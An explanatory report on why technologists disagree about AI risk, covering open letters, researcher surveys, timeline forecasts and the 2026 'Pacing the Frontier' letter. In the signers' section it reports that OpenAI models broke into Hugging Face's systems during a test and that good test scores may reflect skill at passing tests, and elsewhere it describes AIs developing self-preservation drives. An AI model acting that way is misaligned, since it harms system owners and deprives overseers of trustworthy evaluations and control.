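# Why technologists disagree about AI: alarm, calls to slow down, and the building of alternatives

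## What are technologists divided about?

People who build and study artificial intelligence disagree about how dangerous it is and what to do with it. They disagree within companies as well as between companies and their critics. In July 2026, several AI companies backed a public letter defending models that anyone can download, while members of their own staff signed another letter to ask for the means to slow AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a saved copy of the second letter's signatory list, shows 1,134 signatories on 28 July.

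A technologist is anyone who builds, studies or works professionally with software or AI systems. This includes staff at frontier companies (those that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta), academics, founders, developers of open models, and programmers who use chatbots to write code. They share much technical knowledge but reach very different conclusions about AI.

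### The vocabulary

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights or parameters. Training, the expensive part, adjusts these numbers until the model produces useful output. Anyone who has the finished weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it without asking the developer, so much of the disagreement is about who should get them.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that takes in text through an interface, runs a hidden procedure on it and returns text. The hidden part may include several models, plus filters before and after them, so nobody outside the company can be sure what produced the answer. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the complete weights, a full account of the architecture and enough code to run it. Users can then see the probability the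 model gives to every possible next piece of text, which a chat window does not show.

An open-weight model is less open than an "open source" one, although people often use the terms interchangeably. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that Meta releases its Llama models under a restrictive licence and without the training code. A fully open model also comes with its training data and training code, so that others can rebuild it from scratch. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) gives OLMo, from the nonprofit research institute Ai2, as an example, and classes the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as open-weight. The Open Source Initiative's disputed definition falls in between, because it accepts a detailed description of the training data in place of the data.

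The AI industry used to be more open. OpenAI released the code and weights of its first language model, GPT-1, but by GPT-3 it was withholding the weights, according to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, expected everyone to see within a few years that open-sourcing AI "is just not wise". Other observers noted that the secrecy began at about the time the models became commercially valuable, though that timing is consistent with either motive.

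Alignment means making an AI system's aims and actions match what people intend. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of humanity permanently losing control over its future. Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces better AI, so progress accelerates. The worry connecting these ideas is that a system might become far more capable than its makers before anyone has learned to align it, and that self-improvement would leave little time to notice a mistake.

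### How dangerous, and what to do about it

It is tempting to line technologists up from frightened to cheerful. That loses most of what is interesting, because a person's level of fear is a poor guide to what the person wants done. The proposals on offer include slowing AI down, regulating it, spreading it widely, redesigning it and refusing it. Here are six positions that real people hold:

- Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks superhuman AI would wipe humanity out and wants its development stopped. Kaste (2025) reports his view that time is running out.
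- Dario Amodei also takes extinction seriously, and he runs Anthropic, which trains frontier models. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, sets out the case for this combination: only a company at the frontier can do the necessary research on advanced systems, put pressure on rivals to match its commitments, and warn governments credibly.
- Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist and a pioneer of the field, wants superintelligence prohibited for now and AI redesigned. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* identifies him as the founder of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer designs.
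- Emad Mostaque signed calls to pause AI while running Stability AI, which helped create Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download.
- Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, dismisses the catastrophe and fears regulation. He wants everyone to build "as fast and aggressively as they can", in the words that Fortune (2023) quotes.
- Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist whom Google dismissed in 2020, and the linguist Emily Bender think AI is doing serious harm already and regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, ask for regulation of the companies. Some of their allies go further and reject AI products outright.

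In May 2023, Soares, Amodei, Bengio and Mostaque all signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence about extinction. Yet Soares wants AI development stopped, Amodei develops AI, Bengio wants to develop it differently, and Mostaque gave the results away. People who build alternatives are quite often alarmed too. Jie Tang, for example, founded Z.ai, which develops the open-weight GLM models, and he is among the first signers in the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories*, a list of people who want international limits on AI.

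Technologists also disagree about where the danger lies. Soares worries about the AI itself, and Gebru about the companies that own it. Who agrees with whom therefore depends on the question. Soares and Andreessen both expect AI to become enormously powerful, a claim Gebru and Bender regard as sales talk. Andreessen and Gebru both think policy should not focus on extinction. Soares and Gebru would both put restraints on the companies, but Andreessen would not.

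### Four public statements, 2023 to 2025

Some of today's opponents started out in the same community. Justen traces the split to the Extropians, a 1990s mailing list of techno-optimists. Its prominent members included Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 1998 Yudkowsky declared that reaching the Singularity (the point at which machine intelligence transforms everything) as fast as possible was the "Interim Meaning of Life". He then spent years trying to work out how to make such a machine benevolent, found no answer that satisfied him, and now wants AI development shut down.

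The disagreement reached the general public after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It called for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree. Labs and outside experts were to use the pause to write shared safety rules, while other AI research could continue.

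Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Mostaque were among the first 1,100 or so signers, Fortune (2023) reported. The institute now counts 31,810. Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) noted at the time that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had not signed. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, did not sign either, and he explained his decision in an interview excerpted in UCLA Blueprint's *Table Talk* (2023).

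The letter drew a backlash within days, much of it from people who also wanted AI companies reined in. The institute had cited a paper by Gebru, Bender and colleagues as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" poses profound risks. Gebru replied that they had argued nearly the opposite in the paper, that claiming such intelligence for language models was one of the biggest harms. Computing's *'AI doom' letter sparks a backlash* collects this and other objections, including Bender's verdict that the letter was "just dripping with AI hype". In a joint reply, Gebru, Bender and their colleagues said the letter ignored exploited workers and stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and be accountable for their products' output.

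Part of that criticism is fair, because the letter does not mention the workers who filter disturbing material for AI companies or the artists whose work went into the models. The part about synthetic media is too harsh, since the letter calls for watermarking and ways to trace where content came from, and Gebru and her co-authors said they agreed with that request. They also agreed that unelected technology executives should not decide these matters alone. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe the exchange as one between two overlapping communities, "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety", which seems about right. The Future of Life Institute replied in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that concern for present harms does not exclude concern for future ones.

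The letter calling for a six-month moratorium lists measures ranging from new regulators to liability for harm, but Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, complained that it contained no actual proposals. His complaint is stronger against the moratorium's length, because the institute conceded in its FAQs that the governance measures would take longer than six months. Yudkowsky objected that a pause was far too little.

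The May 2023 statement avoided nearly all of this by asking for very little. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war, but it set no deadline and proposed no policy. This time Hinton signed, and so did Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Executives who had not signed the demand to stop training were willing to say that the risk was real. Their signatures show what they say they believe, but are much weaker evidence of what they would give up to reduce the risk.

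Supporters of openness answered in late 2023 with Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which gathered 1,821 signatures. The signers admitted that people can abuse open models, but said that people can abuse proprietary ones too and that public scrutiny makes technology safer. They called the idea that only tight corporate control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They asked for public scrutiny of AI systems, lower barriers to new developers and investment in independent research. The signers included Yann LeCun of Meta, Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral and Joy Buolamwini, who campaigns against biased AI. Mozilla stressed in *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* that they held different views on open-source AI.

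Several people appear on both this list and the extinction statement, including the security expert Bruce Schneier and Taiwan's digital minister Audrey Tang. Staff of EleutherAI, a group that builds open models, also signed each.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. This went further than the institute's earlier request, which had a six-month limit, because the prohibition would have no fixed end date. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

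The signers were also a much wider group. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, they included Bengio, Hinton, Mostaque and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, alongside the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The number of signers has since passed 134,000. The policy writer Dean Ball objected that the statement lacks any detail on how to carry out a moratorium, and that carrying one out would be hard, according to a summary in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that a show of consensus is what gets people to work out the details. Ball's objection still applies to the text as written, because nobody has specified who would judge that scientific consensus had been reached.

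### Two maps of the factions

Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, a 2023 essay by Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, sorts people in the AI debate into doomsayers, reformers and warriors. Doomsayers such as Hinton and Bengio fear human extinction. Reformers such as Gebru and Buolamwini fight present-day discrimination and exploitation. Warriors talk about national security and the race with China, some sincerely and some for money. Schneier and Sanders see the debate as a contest over power and resources. Their remedies include building a publicly directed AI project to compete with AI companies.

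Justen's guide, which covers events up to December 2025, describes a different set of camps from the 2023 essay. Accelerationists had no camp of their own in that essay, but they became a movement known as e/acc and then merged into a "Tech Right" that is well established in Donald Trump's White House. Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, also name accelerationists as one of three dominant groups, alongside existential-risk proponents and critical scholars. The warriors are no longer a distinct faction. Justen observes that nearly everyone in Washington now invokes China, but in support of opposite policies. Some want to deny China advanced chips, while others want to sell chips freely so that the world depends on American technology.

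The people whom Schneier and Sanders called doomsayers have grown in number and now also warn about job losses and concentrated power. They have become divided over Anthropic, which some see as the cautious competitor and others as hypocritical. The reformers have merged into a broader left-leaning opposition to AI.

The largest change is that the argument has spread beyond technologists. In July 2025 Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders both opposed a moratorium that would have punished states for regulating AI, and it failed by 99 votes to 1. In a June 2026 interview with Qureshi (2026), the writer Jasmine Sun discussed the "AI populists" she was tracking, who see AI as another way for corporate elites to gather power and who protest against data centres.

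There are reasons to be cautious about both maps. Justen discloses that his employer receives money from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the AI safety camp. Schneier signed the extinction statement in the spring of 2023, yet criticised the doomsayers later that year. Neither map treats people who build open models as a camp, only as a subject of dispute among the other camps.

### Is "panic" a fair word?

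In September 2026 Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column described the AI labs as "in full panic" about voters, rather than about the technology itself. The labs worried that the public disliked AI and despised data centres. Their worst case was that both parties would rush to slow or stop AI before the election.

Fear of extinction also appears in the same column, but other people express it. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just quit Anthropic, accused the frontier labs of "gambling with our lives". The company's head of alignment science, who was staying, agreed that AI could kill humanity and put the odds above 10% within a decade. He may be badly wrong, but panic usually means fear that overrides judgement, and giving a probability while choosing to stay in the job does not fit that description very well.

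The public statements are generally calmer still. The May 2023 signers asked that reducing AI risk be a "priority". Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who helped with the pause letter, described the 2025 prohibition as "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures". But the pause letter asks whether we should "risk loss of control of our civilization", and Yudkowsky wrote in *TIME* that stopping AI might require destroying "a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

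Gebru and Bender used the word "fearmongering", which is a different charge from panic because a person can spread a misplaced fear calmly. The wording of an open letter is also weak evidence that anyone was panicked or calm. The institute's staff drafted the pause letter with a few advisers, and the other signers saw it only when they were asked to sign.

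## How many AI experts are alarmed, and about what?

Open letters mostly show who was willing to sign them, but surveys also reach researchers who have never signed one. In one of the two largest surveys, about 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their main worry about AI. In the other, the typical researcher put a 5% chance on human extinction or something comparably bad. These findings are compatible, because a person can take a small chance of catastrophe seriously and still worry more about fake videos.

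### What researchers worry about most

The 3% comes from *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a team at University College London (UCL) of people who had posted AI papers to a large online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. The team emailed 99,516 authors in June and July 2024, more than two years ago, and analysed 4,260 responses. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 81% were men.

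The team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. They sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, assigning each answer to up to three. Malicious use was the most common worry (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk (3.4%) ranked behind hype about AI (5.1%) and bias (4.5%). Another 1.4% said that nothing worried them.

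The figure for existential risk is low partly because the team put related concerns in separate categories: alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), general fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Together with existential risk, these come to at most 12%, more than any single category on the list. But combining categories raises the figures for other worries too. Nearly 25% of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. However one groups the answers, a large majority of researchers named something other than AI escaping human control.

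O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. That goes further than the question allows, since a researcher who names one top worry may still think other dangers are likely. The conclusion also fits poorly with another of their results, in which 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI, loosely meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work) is inevitable and 24% disagreed. The team didn't define AGI, though, so some of the 51% may have had something fairly modest in mind.

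Researchers were also much more optimistic than the public. Only 9% thought AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% in a 2023 survey of the British public. But the UCL team also summarises a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public.

Researchers who considered AGI inevitable were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5%, compared with 1% of those who did not). They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. These could be different people within the same group, but the results are one more sign that believing in powerful AI does not determine what a person wants done about it.

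### Where the 5% comes from

The UCL team is critical of most earlier surveys, especially the one behind the 5% figure, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. They object that it treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and asked them to estimate the probability of disaster. They think this reveals very little about how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are.

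Grace and colleagues ran that survey in October 2023. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before, and offered $50 for taking part. They received 2,778 responses, from 15% of the working addresses.

Respondents had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer for the worst outcome was 5%, meaning that at least half of respondents gave it 5% or more. The average (mean) was 9%, though a few very high answers can pull a mean far above the median.

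Suppose nine researchers answer 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 5, 10, 10 and 43%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%. The mean is 9%, even though only three of the nine answered above 5%. If the most worried researcher answers 88% instead of 43%, the mean rises to 14% and the median stays at 5%. Something similar happened in the real surveys. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, which a headline about the mean would have reported as a large fall in alarm, but the typical researcher's answer, the median, was 5% both times.

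Respondents also answered one of three more direct questions about extinction, assigned at random. The first was about the probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the second was about the probability of this happening within 100 years. The median answer to each was 5%. The third was about the probability of the same outcome resulting from humans being unable to control AI, and its median was 10%. The third median should not be higher than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause this outcome. These numbers are therefore rough impressions rather than measurements of the risk.

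They do not hide disagreement, however, as the UCL team suggests. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists still gave the worst outcome at least a 5% chance. Respondents were also divided on what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, with 35% choosing something slower than the current speed and 39% something faster. They agreed more on safety research, which 70% wanted society to make a higher priority.

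The two surveys also had similar results on everyday harms. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. Large-scale manipulation of public opinion was second, at 79%. A researcher who gave those answers and a 5% chance of extinction could easily have told the UCL team that misinformation was the main worry.

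### Was the 2023 survey biased towards alarm?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects several researchers' objections to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the field's main scientific association, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he objected to having to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face noted that the survey left out the main AI ethics conferences.

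Critics also pointed to the survey's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that heavily emphasises existential risk, have also supported AI Impacts, which runs the survey.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that extinction would come up. Of those who started the survey, 95% finished it, so few sceptics could have dropped out in disgust. Her most convincing point is that people who had hardly thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median 5% chance of extinction or a similar outcome, even though they had no obvious reason to seek out a survey on the subject.

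This mostly answers the charge that worried people were overrepresented in the survey. Dietterich's objection to the built-in assumption still applies to the question about long-run outcomes, but the three direct questions about extinction did not require respondents to assume that such machines will exist, and the answers were similar. Van Erven's objection seems right and is hard to dismiss, because nobody can tell what respondents were imagining. AI Impacts concedes that some may have been thinking of a permanent loss of power rather than extinction.

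People may also type "5%" when they mean something far smaller. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, one group first saw the odds of familiar rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning. That group's estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace replies that someone with a tiny number in mind would type 0 or 1 rather than 5. That is plausible for researchers who work with numbers all day, but the survey did not test it.

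AI Impacts, in turn, criticizes the UCL survey for a response rate of only 4%, while the UCL paper reports 7.6%. The figures differ because 7,595 people started the survey but only 4,260 were included in the analysis. AI Impacts' 2023 survey had a higher response rate by either measure. AI Impacts also compared a sample of its respondents with people who had not replied, and found that industry researchers and women were less likely to answer.

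### Tools and agents

Neither survey explains why one researcher says 0% and another 50%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tries to explain the difference by surveying 111 people about the beliefs behind their level of concern. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Most of the invitations went to authors from NeurIPS, a large AI conference. Others went to about 100 PhD students, about 20 of Field's LinkedIn connections, and the fellows of an AI safety programme in Cambridge that also funded the study. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

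Respondents rated nine statements, and the answers tended to go together in two clusters:

- **AI as a controllable tool.** Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, people can simply turn them off if they misbehave, and talk of catastrophe is generally overstated. People with these beliefs tended to want AGI sooner.
- **AI as an uncontrollable agent.** Sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. People with these beliefs tended to want more caution.

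These are clusters of opinions, and one person can hold some from each. Field reports in the abstract that 78% agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (the results table gives 77%). Yet 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, since an engineer can think the public exaggerates the danger of bridges collapsing and still expect other engineers to worry about it.

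Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety research. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. It is the prediction that AIs with very different aims would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which means ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors.

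People who knew these ideas were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

The evidence for that is weak, partly because the link is small. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and −1 means a perfect inverse relationship. Squaring it shows that familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers.

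A correlation also cannot show whether the knowledge or the worry came first. People who are already worried about AI are probably more likely to read about AI safety than people who find the idea silly. The sample included roughly ten safety researchers, who knew the vocabulary from their work, and many of them presumably chose that work because they were worried. They were far more concerned than everyone else, so they alone could account for much of the correlation.

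The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, but a sceptic would be just as hasty to claim the reverse, that alarm comes from not understanding how the systems work.

Field also ran a better test, which was to give people the arguments and see whether they changed their minds. Respondents read one of four passages at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, including one by Stuart Russell on alignment, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got that far in the survey, and each read only a short extract, so more reading might still have an effect. Grace and colleagues found a similar link in their much larger sample, where people who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9% for extinction or a similar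 outcome, against 5% for people who had thought little about it. They warn that those people may have thought about it because they were already worried.

### When the sample leans one way

Survey results can depend more on who is asked than on what the questions say. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential security asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to make their answers public, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the lowest was the same as the typical answer from AI researchers surveyed in 2023.

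This is to be expected, because the organisers invited leaders and prominent thinkers from the communities that work on existential risk, and few people spend their careers on a danger they consider negligible. Many attendees know one another's arguments well, and some had read memos by other attendees before they answered. The poll is good evidence of what this community believes, but almost no evidence of how common those beliefs are among AI researchers.

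The survey shows that even very worried people worry about different things. When asked where their community should direct more effort, 73% of respondents chose the danger of people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. Respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on the danger of AI itself taking over.

In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) compared 2025 survey responses from 76 AI practitioners and 212 members of the public. They asked whether AI's overall effect on society is positive or negative, rather than asking about extinction. Among practitioners, 46% called its present effect negative, compared with 83% of the public. Both groups were most negative about AI's effect on the reliability of information.

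The gap between that 46% and the 9% in the UCL survey is weak evidence that AI researchers have become more negative about their work, because the public's figures also differ widely, from 28% in the earlier British survey to 83% here. The questions were different and the surveys were a couple of years apart, but recruitment probably matters too. Loakman and Lin recruited through university email lists, social media, Reddit and a website where people fill in one another's surveys, and they encouraged respondents to share the link. People with strong feelings about AI are more likely to click on such a link and send it to like-minded friends. The "public" sample was also unusual, since 30% of it worked in technology outside AI. The safest finding is that practitioners were less negative than the public within the same survey, as the UCL team also found.

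### How soon?

People who agree about the danger can still want very different responses if they disagree about when very capable AI will arrive. For someone who expects it next year, a slow programme of research and legislation would finish too late, while someone who expects it in 2050 may think a halt now gives up too much to protect against something decades away.

The 2023 survey shows how much these forecasts depend on the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave even odds by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, 69 years later, though the two ought to be nearly the same thing.

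Recent forecasts from specialists are much earlier, and they have shifted a lot. The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research during that year. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to about 75%. In the spring, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had barely changed and that they were somewhat more confident in them.

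In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they forecast that AI will probably become good enough at AI research in 2027 for a company to prefer it to the best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, gave only even odds of it happening before 2029. The new forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much.

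The main reason was an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. If so, AI is already accelerating research more than it does at this point in the *AI 2027* scenario. But the estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and acknowledge that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt any would overturn the conclusion.

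In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. He also covers the many people who remain sceptical.

Attendees at the February summit had also estimated when there would be even odds that AI could do more than 90% of the jobs of 2025. Their median answer was 2033. Several said their estimates would have been earlier if the question had covered only jobs done at a computer and not manual work. The guest list matters here too, because people who think such AI is far off have less reason to make a career of studying its dangers.

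Each of these forecasts is about a different milestone:

| Who | When | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI authors (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Even odds by 2047 |
| AI authors (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Machines do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Even odds by 2116 |
| Summit attendees | February 2026 | AI can do more than 90% of the jobs of 2025 | Even odds by 2033 (median) |
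| Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project) | Spring 2026 | A company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming | Even odds by mid 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | A company would prefer AI alone to the best human AI researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |

Some of the disagreement arises because people are forecasting different milestones. An AI could take over AI research long before it outperformed the best lawyers, accountants and therapists. But people also disagree about similar milestones. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028, while the AI authors gave even odds of something similar only by 2047. Those authors answered in October 2023, and some may have changed their minds since.

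## Why do people inside AI companies want the means to slow down?

Many of those who want the means to slow down expect AI to do much of AI research before long, and they think competition would prevent any one company from slowing down when that happens. Employees of rival companies made this case together in *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published on 28 July 2026. The signers want a way to slow down in place before anyone needs it, but they do not ask anyone to slow down now.

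### What the letter asks for

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), reprints the letter in full. According to the signers, the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They write that society "may need the option to buy time", but that every company and country faces pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore ask the US government to support work with other countries on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier".

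The statement does not specify the tools, what would justify using them or who would decide. This let people sign without agreeing on how bad the danger is. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). That isn't true of all of them. David Clyde of OpenAI wrote that he was afraid of every path he could see that lacked a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

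Soares, who wants AI development stopped, thought the letter was far too soft. He compared it to a joint statement by engineers who disagree about whether a bridge has a small or a very large chance of collapsing, and who begin by praising the commutes it could offer. thezvi would also have preferred blunter wording, but thought the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures. That is probably right, since some signers had misgivings about even the milder request.

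The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the letter. Sam Altman disclosed that OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. At those two companies at least, staff who signed were therefore not rebelling, and signing took less courage than it would have if their employer had objected.

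### Who signed

Of the 1,134 signatories in akrolsmir's first-day copy of the list, 267 (24%) are anonymous.

| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Share of all signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

The total was 1,224 when thezvi wrote about the letter a day later, and it eventually passed 1,300.

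Those are large numbers for a letter of this kind, but small shares of the companies' staff. Andrew Trask, whose estimates thezvi reproduces, divided the signatures by employee numbers from LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google. The Google figure is probably too high, because it seems to count only Google DeepMind's staff, and some of the signers work elsewhere in Google.

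Not signing is weak evidence of disagreement, because many employees sell software or run offices, and some may not have seen the letter on its first day. Support was much stronger among senior leaders. The signers include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic; Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI; and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta AI. Elon Musk's xAI was notably absent.

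### The signers' own reasons

Seventy signers (6%) added public comments, nearly all under their own names. They may not be typical, since they were willing to let their employers read what they wrote. Their comments are still better evidence of motive than the letter itself, which had to be worded to suit every signer.

The most informative comments describe the writers' own jobs. Nicholas Joseph leads pretraining at Anthropic, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of text. He wrote that the models do more of the work every month, including designing experiments and analysing the results, and that he doesn't know where this will level off. His colleague Alex Cloud used to write code and ask Claude, Anthropic's model, for suggestions. Now Cloud writes no code, and Claude runs the experiments from high-level instructions. Leo Gao of OpenAI expects such automation to reach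 a critical point like that of a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". The other two comments do not establish that prediction, but they do explain why people in these jobs find it believable.

About a quarter of the comments mention a race or competition. Swante Scholz of Google worries that his company is making catastrophe more likely by taking part in the race. Grace Atwood of Anthropic says safety gets a moment of well-meant attention before everyone goes back to racing.

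Others doubt that anyone knows how to align the systems they are building. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google wrote that researchers can test whether an AI behaves well, but "cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters". Training rewards a model for scoring well, which is only roughly the same as behaving well, so good test results could partly reflect skill at passing tests. A week before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Zachary Kenton, who leads a Google team that works on supervising AI, thinks the problem is solvable with more research and time.

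Misuse comes up less often. Dawn Song of Meta has worked on tests in which AI agents find and exploit flaws in real software, and she fears large-scale cyberattacks. An anonymous colleague thinks people exaggerate the best models' hacking abilities, but worries about mediocre models. Attacking hospitals used to take human labour, but a swarm of agents can do it day and night.

Other signers mainly want society to have time to adapt. Shantanu Jain of OpenAI pointed out that AI went from understanding language to superhuman software engineering in about four years, while people have been building institutions to govern human intelligence for longer than anyone remembers. Nate Kratzer of Meta thinks good outcomes are the most likely, but he signed because bad ones are likely enough to prepare for.

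Several people signed with serious doubts:

- Danny Sawyer of Google expects pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than useful. He would still rather have a researched plan than one improvised in a crisis.
- Joshua Achiam of OpenAI does not know what form the tools should take, or whether automated research is the right target. He hopes the tools will not be "expansive or excessive".
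- Luke Drago of Thinking Machines, an AI company, objects that many proposals for a pause would put AI into a few hands. He wants to start early because he expects a crisis to produce a bad mechanism.
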